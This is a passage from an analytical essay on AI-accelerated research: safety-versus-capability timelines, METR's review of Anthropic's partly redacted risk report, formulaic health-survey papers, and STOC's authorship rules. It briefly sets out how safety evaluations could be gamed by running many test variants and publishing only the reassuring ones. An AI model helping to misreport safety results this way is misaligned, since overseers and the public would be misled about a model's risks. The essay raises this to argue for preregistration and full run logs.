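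The result depends heavily on how much labour is assumed to matter relative to experiment compute. If labour mattered twice as much, a speed-up of about three to five times would be enough, before allowing for harder ideas. Even at that lower figure, which problems the agents are given matters a great deal, because a company can use nearly all of the extra labour for capability work.

### Slow down, or use the tools to keep up?

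Some people conclude that companies should hold back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the industry should "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. As Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out, he did so while METR was inside his company measuring its acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that companies could choose to stop or governments could stop them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

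Others argue that safety researchers need the same tools because capability researchers will use them anyway, and a safety team that refused to use agents would fall behind without slowing anyone else. Wen et al. and frmsaul both favour giving agents well-specified safety problems, and frmsaul doubts that this would add much to capabilities.

Both sides can be right. Suppose that, at the old pace, AI would become dangerous in 24 months. Making it safe would take 12 months of experiments that agents can speed up, and 8 months of human judgement and long tests that they can't. The safety work would take 20 months and finish in time.

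Now suppose that agents double the pace of capability research, so AI becomes dangerous in 12 months. Safety researchers who don't use agents finish eight months late. If agents also double the speed of their experiments, the work takes 14 months (6 for experiments and 8 for everything else), which is still two months late. It finishes in time only if capability research also slows, for instance to one and a half times the old pace, which would leave 16 months. In this example, the tools and the slowdown are both necessary. The tools would be enough if agents could speed up all the safety work, but agents are still bad at judging whether a model is safe.

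### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Readers can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern if details of how one company works would help its rivals go faster. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

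METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the published one. Anthropic's published report described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2.

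The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

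An outside evaluator with full access is a useful compromise between publishing everything and trusting the company. One such evaluator caught a misleading impression that public documents alone would not have revealed. But the public has to trust a small group, and the company still decides what that group can publish. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let people outside this arrangement see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

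### More papers than people can check

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a large dataset becomes easy to analyse automatically. They searched for papers that used NHANES, a US national health survey, to link a single factor to a health condition, and found 341. Journals published about four of these papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 between January and early October 2024.

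The researchers looked more closely at 28 of these papers, all about depression. After a standard correction for testing many possible causes, only 13 of the 28 links remained statistically significant. The other 15 may not all be false, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the papers implied. Many papers in the wider set also used only some of the available years of data without giving a good reason, which can hide a search for a favourable result.

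Suchak and colleagues suspect that both AI tools and companies that sell papers contributed to the increase, but they did not show that AI wrote any particular paper. The method needs little AI. At the usual significance threshold, a person who tests 1,000 factors that have no effect will get about 50 apparent discoveries. An agent can run the tests and write up all 50 very quickly.

The same technique could produce misleading evidence about AI safety. A company that wants to release a model could have agents run a hundred versions of a safety test, and could then publish only the five most reassuring results. No agent would have to cheat, because the person instructing them would choose which results to publish.

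### Authors who must answer for their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000 submissions in a year. STOC is testing new policies in response. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. They worry about mediocre work and about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

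STOC lets authors use AI, but every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper. Each person can submit at most five papers. Papers carry their authors' names and are public from the start, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without leaking confidential work.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must appear in the video and can't use an AI-generated presenter. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

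These rules use reviewers' time fairly well. If three of the committee's 99 members had to read each paper, every member would have about 50 papers to read. If the members divided up the videos so that each was watched once, every member would spend about seven hours watching, and reviewers can choose to watch only the videos for papers they doubt. Committees also use outside reviewers, so members read fewer papers than this, but watching a short talk is still a much quicker way to find an author who doesn't understand the work.

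Understanding a paper doesn't make it correct, however. An author can clearly explain a proof that has a subtle mistake, or explain a good one poorly because of nerves. Authors can also rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote for them, which is harder to detect in a recording than by asking a few live questions. The limit of five papers stops one person from flooding the conference, but it doesn't stop a thousand new authors from submitting one paper each. Submissions still slightly exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers thought reasonable to expect, though there might have been more without the rules.

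Holding authors responsible for their work is most effective when they care about their reputation among reviewers. It would do little to stop a thief who uses an AI to break encryption, or a company that sells papers under other people's names. When a developer would gain more from a reassuring safety study than the study's authors could lose, the developer needs a stricter check. Requiring it to publish its plan beforehand and the logs of every run afterwards would let reviewers see any tests it left out.
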